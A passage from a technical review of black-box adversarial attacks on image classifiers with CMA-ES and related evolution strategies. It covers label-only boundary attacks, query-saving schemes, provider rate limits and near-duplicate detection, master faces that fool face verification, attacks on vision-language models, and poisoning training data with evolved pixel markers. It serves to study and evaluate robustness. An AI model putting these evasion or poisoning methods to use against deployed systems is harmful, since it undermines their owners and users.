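| Method | Untargeted success | Median queries | Targeted success | Median queries |
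|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 99.2% | 259 | 100% | 4,692 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7% | 191 | 94.0% | 3,797 |
| (1+1)-ES, Cauchy steps | 97.3% | 63 | 83.2% | 6,049 |
| (1+1)-ES, normal steps | 92.8% | 66 | – | – |
| Random search | 38.2% | 5 | – | – |
| Parsimonious attack | 98.4% | 222 | 100% | 5,116 |

Many images are easy to attack. Random search, which doesn't use the results of earlier queries, fooled the network on 38 percent of all images, and half of those successes took five queries or fewer. The (1+1)-ES is quick on easy images because it can update its search after each query, whereas CMA-ES must first evaluate a whole generation. CMA-ES does better on hard images, and its lead is larger in targeted attacks. Drawing steps from a Cauchy distribution, which produces very long steps far more often than a normal distribution, raised the success rate of the (1+1)-ES by more than four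 percentage points. This fits the idea that the best values of *v* lie far out.

In targeted attacks, full CMA-ES beat the diagonal version by six points. Meunier and colleagues attribute this to the greater precision of the full matrix, but at the default learning rates, the full version replaces less than 0.1 percent of its initial matrix even after 100,000 queries. Its search distribution therefore stayed almost round, while the diagonal version, which learns about 2,500 times faster, changed the shape of its distribution. This suggests that stretching the distribution along individual squares didn't help in these attacks. It doesn't show that learning how the squares interact was useful.

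They also attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. With pixel changes limited to about 0.03 and queries to 20,000, CMA-ES fooled it on 40.2 percent of images and the parsimonious attack on 42 percent. A standard 20-step gradient attack with full access to the network fooled it on only 36 percent. An evaluator who used only that gradient attack would have overestimated the network's robustness.

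### A comparison of three evolution strategies

Researchers often cite *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) as evidence that CMA-ES is the best evolution strategy for this task. Qiu and colleagues attacked three ImageNet networks with CMA-ES, NES and the (1+1)-ES. Each candidate was a 32 × 32 grid with three colour channels, or 3,072 variables, enlarged to cover a 224 × 224 image. Each attack was limited to 10,000 queries, which allowed CMA-ES up to 400 generations of 25 candidates. The table shows the share of attacks on ResNet-50 that succeeded.

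| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.09 | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 83.53% | 99.87% | 100% | 77.09% |
| NES | 35.70% | 89.83% | 98.94% | 4.24% |
| (1+1)-ES | 22.13% | 70.68% | 95.25% | 6.22% |

CMA-ES performed clearly better than the other two methods, especially on hard tasks. At ε = 0.05, the median attack took about 20 queries with all three methods, which is fewer than CMA-ES uses in one generation. For more than half of the images, the experiment therefore only tested whether random noise on a grid can fool the network. The differences between the methods come from the remaining images and from the columns for ε = 0.01 and targeted attacks.

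The version of NES in this test was a weak baseline because it had a population of one, so it moved after every query using an estimate from a single random direction. Cross-entropy is never negative, so an untargeted attack that follows the basic formula always moves in the direction it has just tried, and moves further when the score is higher. Most of that movement is noise. Ilyas and colleagues avoided much of it by using 25 opposite pairs. Their attack would still have looked weak under this query limit, since more than half of its targeted successes took over 10,000 queries. But they attacked a different network and searched over every pixel value, without a grid, so the results are not directly comparable.

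Qiu, Custode and Iacca also report an unusually low success rate for the (1+1)-ES, 69.5 percent on Inception v3. Meunier and colleagues reached 87.6 percent with normal steps and 95.2 percent with Cauchy steps, using the same limit on pixel changes, the same number of queries and a similar grid of 30 × 30 squares. The two groups enforced the limit differently. Qiu, Custode and Iacca list a starting point drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and then clip each value to 0.05. Taken literally, this puts 96 percent of the values at the limit before the search begins, and small steps then change almost nothing. Neither paper tested whether this explains the gap.

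Covariance adaptation can't explain why CMA-ES won if the program used anything like the default settings. Over 400 generations, the default rates replace about 0.05 percent of the initial matrix, and learning even a single dominant direction would take about ten times that long. Step-size control had little time to act either. With 3,072 variables, the path that controls σ averages over roughly 330 generations, but a successful untargeted attack at ε = 0.05 took 281 queries on average, or about 11 generations. In that time σ could change by about 3 percent.

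The most likely explanation is the population, since averaging the better candidates out of 25 cancels many of their random errors. Qiu, Custode and Iacca give the same explanation but say it needs further investigation. They do not name their software or its learning rates, so they may have used a version that learns faster. A test on the same images with 25 candidates and a cloud that stays round would settle the question. Without that test, the experiment supports using a population but provides little evidence about whether adapting the covariance matrix helps.

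### When only the label is visible

With label-only access, a search from the original image starts on the kind of plateau described earlier. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by replacing the missing probability with a measure of robustness. They added noise to each candidate 50 times and used the resulting labels to estimate how robustly the network classified it as the target class. With 50 candidates per gradient estimate, each estimate took 2,500 queries. The median targeted attack took 2.7 million queries, over 200 times as many as with probabilities. The attack succeeded on 90 of 100 images.

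Later attacks with CMA-ES changed the problem. They start from an image that the network already misclassifies, however different it looks, and minimize

*F*(*x′*) = ‖*x′* − *x*‖ + *P*(*x′*),

where ‖*x′* − *x*‖ is the Euclidean distance to the original image. *P* is zero if the network misclassifies *x′* and very large or infinite otherwise. Calculating the distance takes no queries. The result of such an attack is a distance rather than a success rate. For a 224 × 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 0.05 gives a distance of 19.4. A distance of 3 corresponds to a typical change of two brightness steps per value.

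Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to face recognition networks in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. They used the (1+1)-CMA-ES, a (1+1)-ES that also adapts a covariance matrix after each success. They kept only the diagonal of the matrix and searched over 45 × 45 × 3 = 6,075 variables. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), they also shifted the random steps towards the original image, so that most candidates start closer to it than the parent.

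In a face verification test against the SphereFace network, the mean squared change to the image fell by a factor of 18 between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, but by only another factor of seven between 5,000 and 100,000 queries.

Tajima and Ono (2024), in *EvolBA*, searched all 150,528 pixel values of an ImageNet photograph, again with a diagonal matrix. Their attack moves along the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes:

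1. Start from random noise that the network misclassifies, and use binary search to find the point on the line to the original image where the answer changes.
2. Sample candidates around that point, query them all, and combine them into one direction. Steps to misclassified images count positively, and steps to correctly classified ones count negatively.
3. Move in that direction, halving the step if the network classifies the new image correctly.
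4. Use binary search to move towards the original again, and repeat from step 2.

The table shows the mean distance over 50 images after 30,000 queries for this attack and two other attacks. The Boundary Attack takes random steps along the boundary, and HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's orientation from the labels of nearby random points. ViT is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

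| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolBA | 3.09 | 3.52 | 1.85 | 3.08 |
| HopSkipJump | 3.28 | 3.07 | 31.48 | 3.37 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.86 | 4.28 | 2.05 | 3.65 |

EvolBA beat the Boundary Attack on every network. It did slightly better than HopSkipJump on two networks, slightly worse on one, and far better on Inception v3, where HopSkipJump barely worked. The other two attacks did not have this problem, so the result probably reflects a specific failure of HopSkipJump, perhaps from a bad starting point.

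The starting point matters most when queries are scarce. Tajima and Ono also tried replacing the fine detail of the original image with detail from a fractal pattern, which often fools a network while leaving the broad shapes visible. On Inception v3, starting from this image gave a mean distance of 12 after 2,000 queries, compared with 22 when starting from random noise, but the two were equal after 30,000 queries.

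Their tuning runs also provide a rare direct test of whether learning the matrix matters. On ten images, they varied the main learning rate from 0.00001, at which the diagonal hardly changes during an attack, to 0.4, at which nearly all the information from earlier generations is lost within a few generations. The final distance stayed between 2.19 and 2.48. The best rate, 0.1, gave a distance 8 percent smaller than the lowest rate did. By comparison, changing the initial σ from 0.1 to 0.001 reduced the distance from 19 to 2.4.

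### DACES

DACES, a more recent label-only attack (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026, *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*), uses CMA-ES with a population of about 23. It starts the search at the original image, so the first changes are small. But the network usually classifies the whole first generation correctly, and the penalty then can't be used to rank the candidates. Ranking them only by distance from the original would pull the search back towards it.

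DACES therefore begins with a search that keeps the centre fixed and multiplies σ by a constant factor every generation, so the cloud expands until it reaches images that the network misclassifies. The normal CMA-ES update begins only after this search. With the search included, the attack found an adversarial example for every image.

Like the other label-only attacks, DACES adapts only the diagonal of *C*. On ImageNet it also searches a coarser image and enlarges the result. Duwe and colleagues tested two ways of enlarging it, and uniform squares worked slightly better than smooth interpolation.

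The main saving comes from not querying every candidate. The attacker can calculate all the distances without the network, and candidates far from the original are more likely to fool it. DACES uses this in three stages:

1. While the population is far from the boundary, it queries only the candidate closest to the original. If the network misclassifies that one, the attack assumes that it misclassifies the others too and ranks them all by distance.
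2. Once the network has classified the closest candidate correctly, the attack queries the nearest 30 percent or so of the population.
3. When the network classifies at least three quarters of that group correctly, the attack queries everyone.

The search can go back from the third stage to the second, but never to the first. In the first stage, a generation takes one query instead of 23. Over a whole attack, the scheme allows 80 percent more generations for the same number of queries. The first-stage assumption can be wrong, since a distant image may still get the correct label, but a mistake affects only that generation's ranking.

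Duwe and colleagues compared DACES with four other attacks on 200 images per network, allowing 30,000 queries per image. Their main measure adds up the distance over the course of the attack, so quick progress and a good final result both lower the score, and lower is better. The Triangle Attack and CGBA use the geometry of the boundary, and the (1+1)-CMA-ES is the attack Dong and colleagues developed for faces.

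| Test | DACES | HopSkipJump | CGBA | Triangle Attack | (1+1)-CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average of 7 networks | 146,325 | 186,050 | 303,547 | 257,215 | 255,207 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 107,729 | 122,970 | 377,780 | 191,133 | 213,668 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 214,425 | 218,035 | 103,177 | 380,992 | 379,982 |
| CIFAR-100, average of 4 networks | 40,819 | 36,100 | 32,021 | 85,331 | 90,818 |
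| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 21,241 | 5,535 | 25,140 | 67,023 | 17,672 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 101,338 | 127,058 | 52,114 | 156,501 | 307,931 |

According to the abstract, DACES has the best average performance on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The paper's table supports this only for ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, CGBA and HopSkipJump both have better averages, and HopSkipJump's score on the CIFAR-100 version of ResNet-50 is almost four times better than DACES's. Even the older (1+1)-CMA-ES beats DACES on all three convolutional networks, and it has the worst average only because it did so badly on the vision transformer.

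Scores on ImageNet also vary a lot between networks. DACES has the best score on four of the seven networks, all of them ResNets. CGBA has the best score on the other three, but it does very badly on several ResNets, which greatly worsens its average. An attacker who could run several methods and keep the best result for each image would gain from including DACES, which lowers the average distance on ImageNet from 2.26 to 1.44.

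The evidence on running time is stronger. An ImageNet attack on a single GPU took 25 seconds with DACES, 75 with CGBA, 126 with the Triangle Attack and 301 with the (1+1)-CMA-ES. A population helps because the GPU can evaluate many images at once, while the (1+1)-CMA-ES needs each result before it can produce the next candidate. On CIFAR-100, however, DACES and CGBA took nearly identical times. HopSkipJump ran only on CPUs, where it was about 9 percent slower than DACES.

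### Random search and transfer

A search can also do well without a covariance matrix. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes one square patch at a random position in each step and keeps the new image if it scores better. The patches keep the perturbation at or near the limit ε, where the best changes tend to be. On ImageNet, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best recent attack with the same kind of limit. It sometimes beat gradient attacks that had full access to the network.

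Square Attack resembles a (1+1)-ES with built-in knowledge that useful changes to an image are local, uniform over small areas and as large as the limit allows. CMA-ES would have to learn this structure from its samples, which takes more than a few thousand queries. Anyone who proposes a new CMA-ES attack with score-based access should therefore compare it with Square Attack. Qiu, Custode and Iacca compared only evolution strategies with one another, so their results don't show whether CMA-ES would outperform Square Attack.

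Transfer attacks avoid most or all of the queries by building the adversarial example on a substitute network. They work fairly often when any wrong answer will do, but getting the target network to give a particular wrong answer is much harder. Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack on a commercial service in which only 18 percent of targeted examples worked, even though the attackers had built them to fool several networks at once. If no suitable substitute is available, the attacker has to train one. *You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) points out that this can be expensive and require a lot of labelled data.

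An attacker who has a similar network can reasonably try transfer first, because a failed attempt takes only one query. Evolution strategies are more useful when transfer fails, or when an evaluator wants to know how weak one particular network is.

### How providers limit and detect heavy querying

Prices and rate limits make long searches less practical. In 2018, one commercial image classifier charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries beyond a free allowance, according to Ilyas and colleagues. At that price, an average successful CMA-ES attack on ResNet-50 in the three-way comparison would have cost less than a dollar, a label-only attack with 30,000 queries $72, and the median label-only NES attack about $6,500. Price alone therefore discourages only the least efficient methods. A cap on queries per user has more effect, and *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) notes that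 a system may lock out anyone who queries it too often.

Providers can also return labels without probabilities. This removes the graded fitness that makes score-based attacks quick, but it also makes the service less useful to honest customers. The label-only attacks above still work against this defense, though they need more queries.

The pattern of queries is another warning sign. The single-image attacks described so far all send the network hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures, which few ordinary users would do. Willmott and colleagues suggest that a defender could compare each query with earlier ones and lock out users who submit too many slight variations of the same image.

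They also tested the limits of this defence by searching for a universal perturbation, one change that fools the network on many images, while querying each image only once. CMA-ES worked best on ImageNet with a 3 × 3 pixel tile repeated across the image. The tile has 27 variables, so this is one of the few attacks in this section where CMA-ES could have learned a full covariance matrix, which takes about 1,500 candidates. After queries on 40,000 images, the pattern fooled ResNet-50 on 67 percent of new images but Inception v3 on only 22 percent.

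Forcing the network to give a chosen wrong answer took 40 million queries and worked on about 21 percent of images. Willmott and colleagues call this impractical. Checking for near-duplicates therefore stops the quickest attacks on single images, but a provider still needs to limit total use to stop slower ones.

### The cost for vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and text as input and reply in text. They are much larger than image classifiers, so each query takes more computation. In *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, Guan, Jin and Wang (2026) searched for adversarial images with a two-point gradient estimate similar to NES. They allowed 50,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) on one A100 graphics processor. The search took 10.3 hours for InstructBLIP, 19.4 for LLaVA and 29.5 for MiniGPT-4.

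That is between 0.7 and 2.1 seconds per pass, whereas DACES, running on a newer processor, took less than a millisecond per query on ImageNet classifiers. All three are open models from 2023, built on language models with 13 billion parameters, so these times are a poor guide to how long attacks on current commercial systems would take. They do show that queries can be slow, since one pass through the slowest of these models took about as long as the fastest complete training run on CIFAR-10.

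## What happens when the search runs over scenes or faces instead of pixels?

CMA-ES is much better suited to searching over short descriptions of images than over their pixels. Ten numbers can place and aim a virtual camera, and CMA-ES can learn a full covariance matrix for ten numbers in a few hundred evaluations. The images that fool the network also look ordinary, such as a chair seen from a slightly different angle. But a face generator may take 512 numbers, too many for CMA-ES to learn a full matrix in the number of evaluations researchers have allowed.

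### From pixels to scene variables

A program has to turn each candidate into an image before the network can classify it. This may be a renderer, which draws a picture of a 3D scene, or a generator, a neural network that has learned to produce realistic images. The attacker minimizes

*F*(*s*) = *p*_y(*G*(*s*)),

where *s* lists the variables, *G* is the renderer or generator, and *p*_y is the probability of the correct class, as before.

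Scene variables interact. If the camera moves left without turning, the object drifts towards the right edge of the picture, so position and aim often need to change together. The variables also have different scales, since camera position is a distance and the width of the view is an angle. CMA-ES can learn these interactions and scales from its samples.

Even when a renderer can compute gradients, they are often little help. Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent*, give the example of an object that turns slightly and uncovers part of the background. Some pixels change abruptly, so a gradient search can get stuck.

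CMA-ES can fool an image classifier by searching over only three variables. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) tested two CMA-ES attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, each with 720 queries per image. One varied 1,024 pixels, and the other varied only how much to darken red, green and blue. Both fooled the network on every image tested. The average perturbation was 1 percent for the pixel search and 17 percent for the colour search, but such percentages are a poor guide to how altered an image looks. On one traffic sign, a pixel change of 4 percent made the picture visibly fuzzy.

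### CMA-Search

Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) trained networks on about half a million rendered images, then used CMA-ES to look for views that the networks misclassified. Their method, CMA-Search, described in *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, accepts only scenes that could have appeared in training. An earlier search with a 3D renderer, *Strike With a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2019), looked for strange poses outside the training distribution.

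The training images show 440 objects, 40 in each of 11 categories such as chairs, guitars and knives. Each object appears in 1,000 images with random camera and light settings. All the objects have the same plain material and background, so the network cannot use either as a clue. The camera has ten variables:

- three for its position
- three for the point it looks at
- three for which way is up
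- one for the width of its view

Each scene has between one and four lights, and each light has 11 variables for its position, direction, size and colour. The search works as follows:

1. Start from the camera or light variables of a correctly classified image, with *C* as the identity matrix.
2. Sample λ candidates, render an image of each and query the network.
3. If the network misclassifies one of them, stop.
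4. Otherwise, rank the candidates by the probability of the correct category, lowest first. Update the centre and *C*, and repeat from step 2 for up to 15 generations.

Madan and colleagues used the pycma library but do not give the population size, λ. The default for ten variables is ten, which would limit a camera search to 150 images over 15 generations. At the default learning rates, those 15 generations replace about 40 percent of the initial covariance matrix, compared with less than 0.1 percent in the pixel attacks on ImageNet.

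The paper's headline figures come from one network, a ResNet18 trained from scratch, which failed on about 71 percent of images when the camera moved and 42 percent when the light changed. *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives results for seven networks, including three vision transformers.

| Network | Accuracy on random views | Failure found by moving the camera | Failure found by changing the light |
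|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |

These rates are approximate because each is an average over ten repeats with 20 images. The standard error for the 71 percent figure is about three percentage points if every repeat used new images, and about ten if all the repeats used the same 20.

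For ResNet18, the camera variables changed by an average of 1.83 percent of their range, and the light variables by 6.52 percent. Even a small percentage can be noticeable when the camera is close to the object. In two examples from the first version of the paper, *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021), the camera moved around the object by about 1 degree in one and about 12 degrees in the other.

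To try the method on photographs, Madan and colleagues replaced the renderer with a network that estimates how a photograph would look from a slightly different position. The search then has only three variables, the camera's movements along each axis. It found views that fooled a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches images to text. The researchers left out blurry views, but they could not be sure that the rest belonged to the distribution of ImageNet photographs. In the 2025 version, they also report failures on Co3D, a collection of real objects seen in various poses.

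### Finding failures and measuring how often they occur

The 71 percent figure is the share of correctly classified images for which the search found a failure nearby, not the network's error rate. ResNet18 misclassifies 25 percent of random views, so someone picking views at random would need only four on average to find a mistake. It is more informative that many mistakes lie very close to views the network classifies correctly.

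A simpler experiment by Madan and colleagues shows the difference between the two measures more clearly. They trained networks to distinguish two classes of points, one with every coordinate between −10 and 10 and the other with every coordinate between 20 and 40. The networks classified more than 99 percent of new points correctly, but unless the training set was very large, CMA-Search found a misclassified point of the same class near almost every one of them.

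The failures lay near the boundary between the classes, a region that a random test set will almost certainly miss. With 20 variables, the chance that every coordinate of a point from the first class is above 5 is about one in a trillion. A search can move steadily into that corner.

An evaluator who wants to know how often a network fails in use has to test it on randomly chosen scenes. Random testing can easily miss rare failures, since 40,000 scenes have only a 4 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in a million scenes. A search can find such failures, but it can't prove that there are none.

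### Biased training data

Researchers often attribute a network's mistakes on unusual views to dataset bias. Photographers tend to show a chair upright and from the front, so a network trained on their pictures may do badly on other views. Madan and colleagues removed this bias by drawing the camera and light settings for training and testing from the same uniform distributions. The networks still made mistakes, which were spread across the whole range of settings instead of clustering at odd angles.

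This is good evidence that such failures can occur without a mismatch between training and test images, though a shortage of data could still explain them. Taking just two values for each of the ten camera variables gives 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 images per object cover the possible views very thinly, even before the lights vary.

The experiment with simple points supports this explanation. Networks became harder to fool once they had enough data, but going from 20 to 100 variables raised the required amount almost a hundredfold. With 500 variables, 10 million training points were not enough. The random starting parameters also mattered. One network trained on 100,000 points was hard to fool, but networks trained on the same data from other starting parameters had a failure near 99 percent of points.

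Madan and colleagues take their results as support for the theory that, with many variables, most points lie close to the true boundary between classes, so a small error in the learned boundary affects many of them. They could plot the true boundary for the simple points but not for images, because it is hard to say exactly where a chair becomes a table. The evidence for the theory is therefore weaker for the rendered objects.

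### Training on the worst rotations and shifts

Adding failures to the training set once may not help. In the experiment with 100 variables, Madan and colleagues added 20,000 of them to 100,000 training points, and CMA-Search still found a failure near every point it tried. Adversarial training goes further by searching for new failures as the network changes. It minimizes the average of

max *L*(*W*, *T*_t(*x*), *y*) over all allowed *t*

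over the training images *x*, where *W* stands for the network's parameters and *T*_t moves or distorts the image according to the variables *t*.

*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) used evolution strategies to find the worst affine transformation *t* for each image. The six variables are a horizontal and a vertical shift of up to 3 pixels, a rotation of up to 30 degrees, a shear of up to 20 degrees, and separate horizontal and vertical scales between 0.6 and 1.4. Trying every combination of ten values for each variable would take a million queries per image. CMA-ES with its default population uses nine queries per generation, and the (1+1)-ES uses one.

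The program also saves each image's search distribution and continues from it in the next pass through the data, assuming that the worst distortion changes gradually as the network learns. With six variables, each distribution can be stored as 28 numbers. Storing a full covariance matrix over the pixel values of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take almost 4 terabytes.

When the same search continues for many passes, σ tends to shrink almost to zero, and the search stops reacting to changes in the network. Barbany Mayor therefore resets σ in the (1+1)-ES when it falls below about 60 percent of its starting value. For CMA-ES, Barbany Mayor aims to keep the determinant of *C*, which measures the volume of the cloud, at 1. The paper's formula divides *C* by its determinant, but with *n* variables it should divide by the *n*th root of the determinant.

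The resulting networks were more robust to these distortions. Adding randomly distorted copies of the images before training gave worse results than ordinary training.

### Alternating sampling with gradient steps

Some attacks have a useful gradient for only part of the problem. In a patch attack, the attacker covers part of an image with a printed pattern. The gradient shows how to change the pattern's colours, but its location is a whole number of pixels and has no gradient. Venkatesh and colleagues handle both parts with a method they call ASD. Each generation has four steps:

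1. Sample a set of candidates from a normal distribution, as in CMA-ES.
2. Improve each one with several gradient steps, changing only the variables that have a gradient and keeping every value within its limits.
3. Calculate the network's loss on each improved candidate, and keep those with the highest loss.
4. Use these to update the centre and covariance matrix.

The sampling step can jump between regions that a gradient search would not move between, and the gradient steps improve each candidate within its region. Unlike standard CMA-ES, the published update weights candidates by their loss instead of their rank, so rescaling the loss can change the search.

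The gradient steps add a lot of computation. With 20 candidates and ten gradient steps each, for example, one generation takes 200 forward passes and 200 backward passes, or about as much computation as 600 queries. In adversarial training, the program repeats this for every training image on every pass through the data.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested ASD on patch attacks and on 3D traffic signs with realistic limits on pose, lighting and material. They report that on both tasks, networks trained with ASD were more robust than those trained with existing methods. They built their own traffic-sign test because no standard one existed, so the results on that task compare ASD only with the methods they chose to run.

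### Master faces

Face verification systems turn a photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and accept two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are close enough. A master face is one image that a system accepts as many different people. Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022), in *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, searched for master faces by maximizing the share of stored faces that each candidate matched.

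Their candidates are inputs to StyleGAN, a network that turns 512 numbers into a realistic face with about 3 million pixel values. The generator keeps the search among images that look like faces, and the problem is much harder without it. For a system called Dlib, Friedlander and colleagues found nine embeddings that together matched 92 percent of people. When they trained another network to turn these embeddings into pictures, Dlib detected a face in only two of the nine, and the best picture matched about 2 percent of people.

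The search used LM-MA-ES, the limited-memory relative of CMA-ES described earlier, with a small network to predict which candidates would do well. After each generation, this success predictor was trained on up to 5,000 recent candidates to recognize the best 5 percent. The search then sampled 1,000 new candidates and evaluated only 22 of them, choosing those with better predictions more often so that fewer evaluations went to poor candidates.

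Each run had 26,400 evaluations. The table shows what share of 1,711 people the best single face matched. The search had not used these people's photographs.

| Method | Dlib | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 4.7% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| CMA-ES | 16.3% | 16.4% | 15.5% |
| LM-MA-ES | 18.0% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| LM-MA-ES with success predictor | 21.6% | 16.6% | 17.6% |

The predictor clearly helped on Dlib, but on the other two systems it changed the result by less than the sampling error of about one percentage point. Ordinary CMA-ES came close to LM-MA-ES, although its default learning rates replace only about 5 percent of its covariance matrix in this many evaluations. Most of the improvement over random search therefore didn't depend on learning the full matrix.

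To match more people, Friedlander and colleagues removed everyone the first face had matched, searched for another face, and repeated this until they had nine faces. Together, the nine faces matched 64 percent of the 5,749 people in a collection when tested on Dlib, and 44 percent on both FaceNet and SphereFace. They matched far fewer on three newer systems: 9 percent on MagFace and 6 to 7 percent on two versions of ElasticFace.

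Those systems were set to accept about one in 1,000 pairs of different people, so nine random faces would cover at most about 0.9 percent. The master faces covered seven to ten times that share, but this search was run and evaluated on the same people, which favours the attack. The figures are for systems from 2022 or earlier and fall sharply from the older systems to the newer ones, so they are not a guide to current products.

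*Fooling contrastive language-image pretrained models with CLIPMasterPrints* applies a similar idea to CLIP. A single image that is unrecognizable to people can match many unrelated text descriptions better than real photographs do. If it were added to an image database, it could appear at the top of the results for many searches.

### Letting people judge similarity

Distances between pixel values often don't match how similar two images look to people. Salamati and colleagues instead had people pick the most similar images. People find this easier than rating each image on a scale, and it is enough for CMA-ES, which needs only the best few candidates.

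In each generation, the program samples up to 20 images and removes those that the network still classifies correctly. A participant then picks the five that look most like the original, and the program uses them to update the search distribution. The participant doesn't have to rank the five, so the program can give them equal weight.

Human time limits this search much more than network queries do. Finding an adversarial example took around ten rounds. If each round takes 30 seconds, that is five minutes per image, or more than 80 hours for 1,000 images. The population also has to stay small, because nobody can compare hundreds of pictures at once.

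Salamati and colleagues also asked 20 students and researchers to make the same choices, to check whether the result depended on one person's eyesight or taste. The participants largely agreed with each other, and their choices could differ from those based on pixel distance.

The method also fooled a network trained to withstand any change below a fixed limit per pixel. The altered images looked the same as the originals to people. This is consistent with the network's training, because a change that people barely notice can still exceed the limit.

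## How has CMA-ES been used to corrupt training data?

Chaudhury and Yamasaki used CMA-ES to choose a few pixels to change in every training image, with a different pattern for each class. Changing one pixel per image was enough to ruin a network's accuracy on photographs of house numbers. But randomly placed pixels did about as much damage in that test, so most of the harm came from the type of corruption rather than the search. The search did make a clear difference on two sets of small greyscale images.

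### The nested problem

The attacker controls the training images but not the training itself. For a corruption pattern δ, training produces the parameters θ\*(δ), and the attacker looks for the δ that maximizes

*L*_clean(θ\*(δ)) − *L*_corrupted(θ\*(δ), δ).

This is the objective from the first section, with the more finely graded cross-entropy loss in place of the error rate.

Subtracting the loss on corrupted data rules out patterns that make the images unreadable. A developer would notice those, because the network would also do badly on its training data. With a successful pattern, training accuracy is close to 100 percent. Accuracy would also be high on a validation set taken from the same corrupted images, so the developer would find the problem only by testing on clean images.

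Chaudhury (2020), in *Understanding Generalization in Neural Networks for Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, a doctoral dissertation that extends the original paper, argues that ordinary gradients cannot solve this problem. Clean images do not contain the pattern, so the gradient of the clean loss with respect to δ is zero. That is true only while the network stays fixed. The pattern does affect the clean loss, because it changes the parameters that training produces. At a minimum of the training loss, the effect is

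d*L*_clean/dδ = −*g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*M*.

Here *g* is the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the parameters, *H* is the Hessian of the corrupted training loss, and *M* contains the rate at which each entry of δ changes the gradient of that training loss. The small network that Chaudhury and Yamasaki used for colour images has about 1.3 million parameters, so its *H* has 1.8 trillion entries. Approximations can avoid computing *H* in full, but they do not help to choose the position of a changed pixel because, as in the patch attacks described earlier, position has no gradient.

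CMA-ES avoids both difficulties, and the search has fairly few variables. Each changed pixel needs three numbers in a greyscale image, two for its position and one for its brightness, or five in a colour image. A one-pixel pattern for each of ten classes therefore has 30 variables in greyscale and 50 in colour, and a ten-pixel colour pattern for each class has 500. Choosing a value for every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image for each class would take 30,720 variables. But learning a full covariance matrix for just 50 variables takes about 5,000 evaluations at the default settings, and each evaluation here trains a network.

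### Why one pixel can replace a shape

Suppose every training image of a 3 has a white pixel near the top left corner, and every image of a 7 has one near the bottom. To recognize these digits by shape, a network has to combine strokes that vary with the handwriting. Detecting a single pixel is much simpler and works on every training image, so the network can lower its loss quickly by relying on the pixel. Once the loss is close to zero, the gradients are too, so further training teaches the network little about shapes. The network then does poorly on clean test images, which don't have the pixel.

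Two of Chaudhury's experiments support this explanation. In the first, he marked only some of the classes in MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Accuracy on clean images fell almost linearly as he marked more classes. If seven of ten classes have markers, a training image without a marker must belong to one of the other three. The network therefore tends to assign every clean image to one of those three and misclassify images from the seven marked classes.

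In the second experiment, he pasted each class's marker onto test images from all the classes. A network trained on digits with one evolved pixel predicted the marker's class for about 94 percent of these images, though only a tenth belonged to that class.

Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues had already used such a shortcut, which they designed by hand without any search. According to Chaudhury and Yamasaki, Jacobsen's group placed a pixel that encodes the class in the leftmost column of each training image. This pattern was the main earlier method for comparison.

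### Scoring a candidate

Each generation of the search has five steps:

1. Sample λ patterns from the search distribution.
2. For each pattern, alter the training images and train a small convolutional network on them from scratch.
3. Measure the network's loss on the corrupted training images and on the clean originals.
4. Train a second classifier, called a discriminator, to tell corrupted images from clean ones, and record its error rate *e*.
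5. Combine these measurements into a fitness value, and update the centre, σ and *C*.

The search uses no test images and returns the pattern with the best score from any generation. That score comes from a single noisy training run, so it is probably partly luck. According to the dissertation, the networks in step 2 train with the Adam optimizer on a small subset of the data. The 2020 paper does not give the length of each training run, or the population size and number of generations needed to work out how many networks the search trained.

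The paper also appears to contain a sign error. It prints the fitness, which CMA-ES is supposed to maximize, as

(*L*_corrupted − *L*_clean) + (1 − 2*e*).

A harmful pattern makes *L*_clean large, which lowers the first term. It also makes corrupted images easy to recognize, which raises the second. The two terms therefore pull in opposite directions. Chaudhury's dissertation instead gives

(*L*_clean − *L*_corrupted) + 2(1 − 2*e*),

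where a harmful pattern raises both. The table compares the two formulas for an invented harmful pattern and one that has no effect.

| | Harmful pattern | Harmless pattern |
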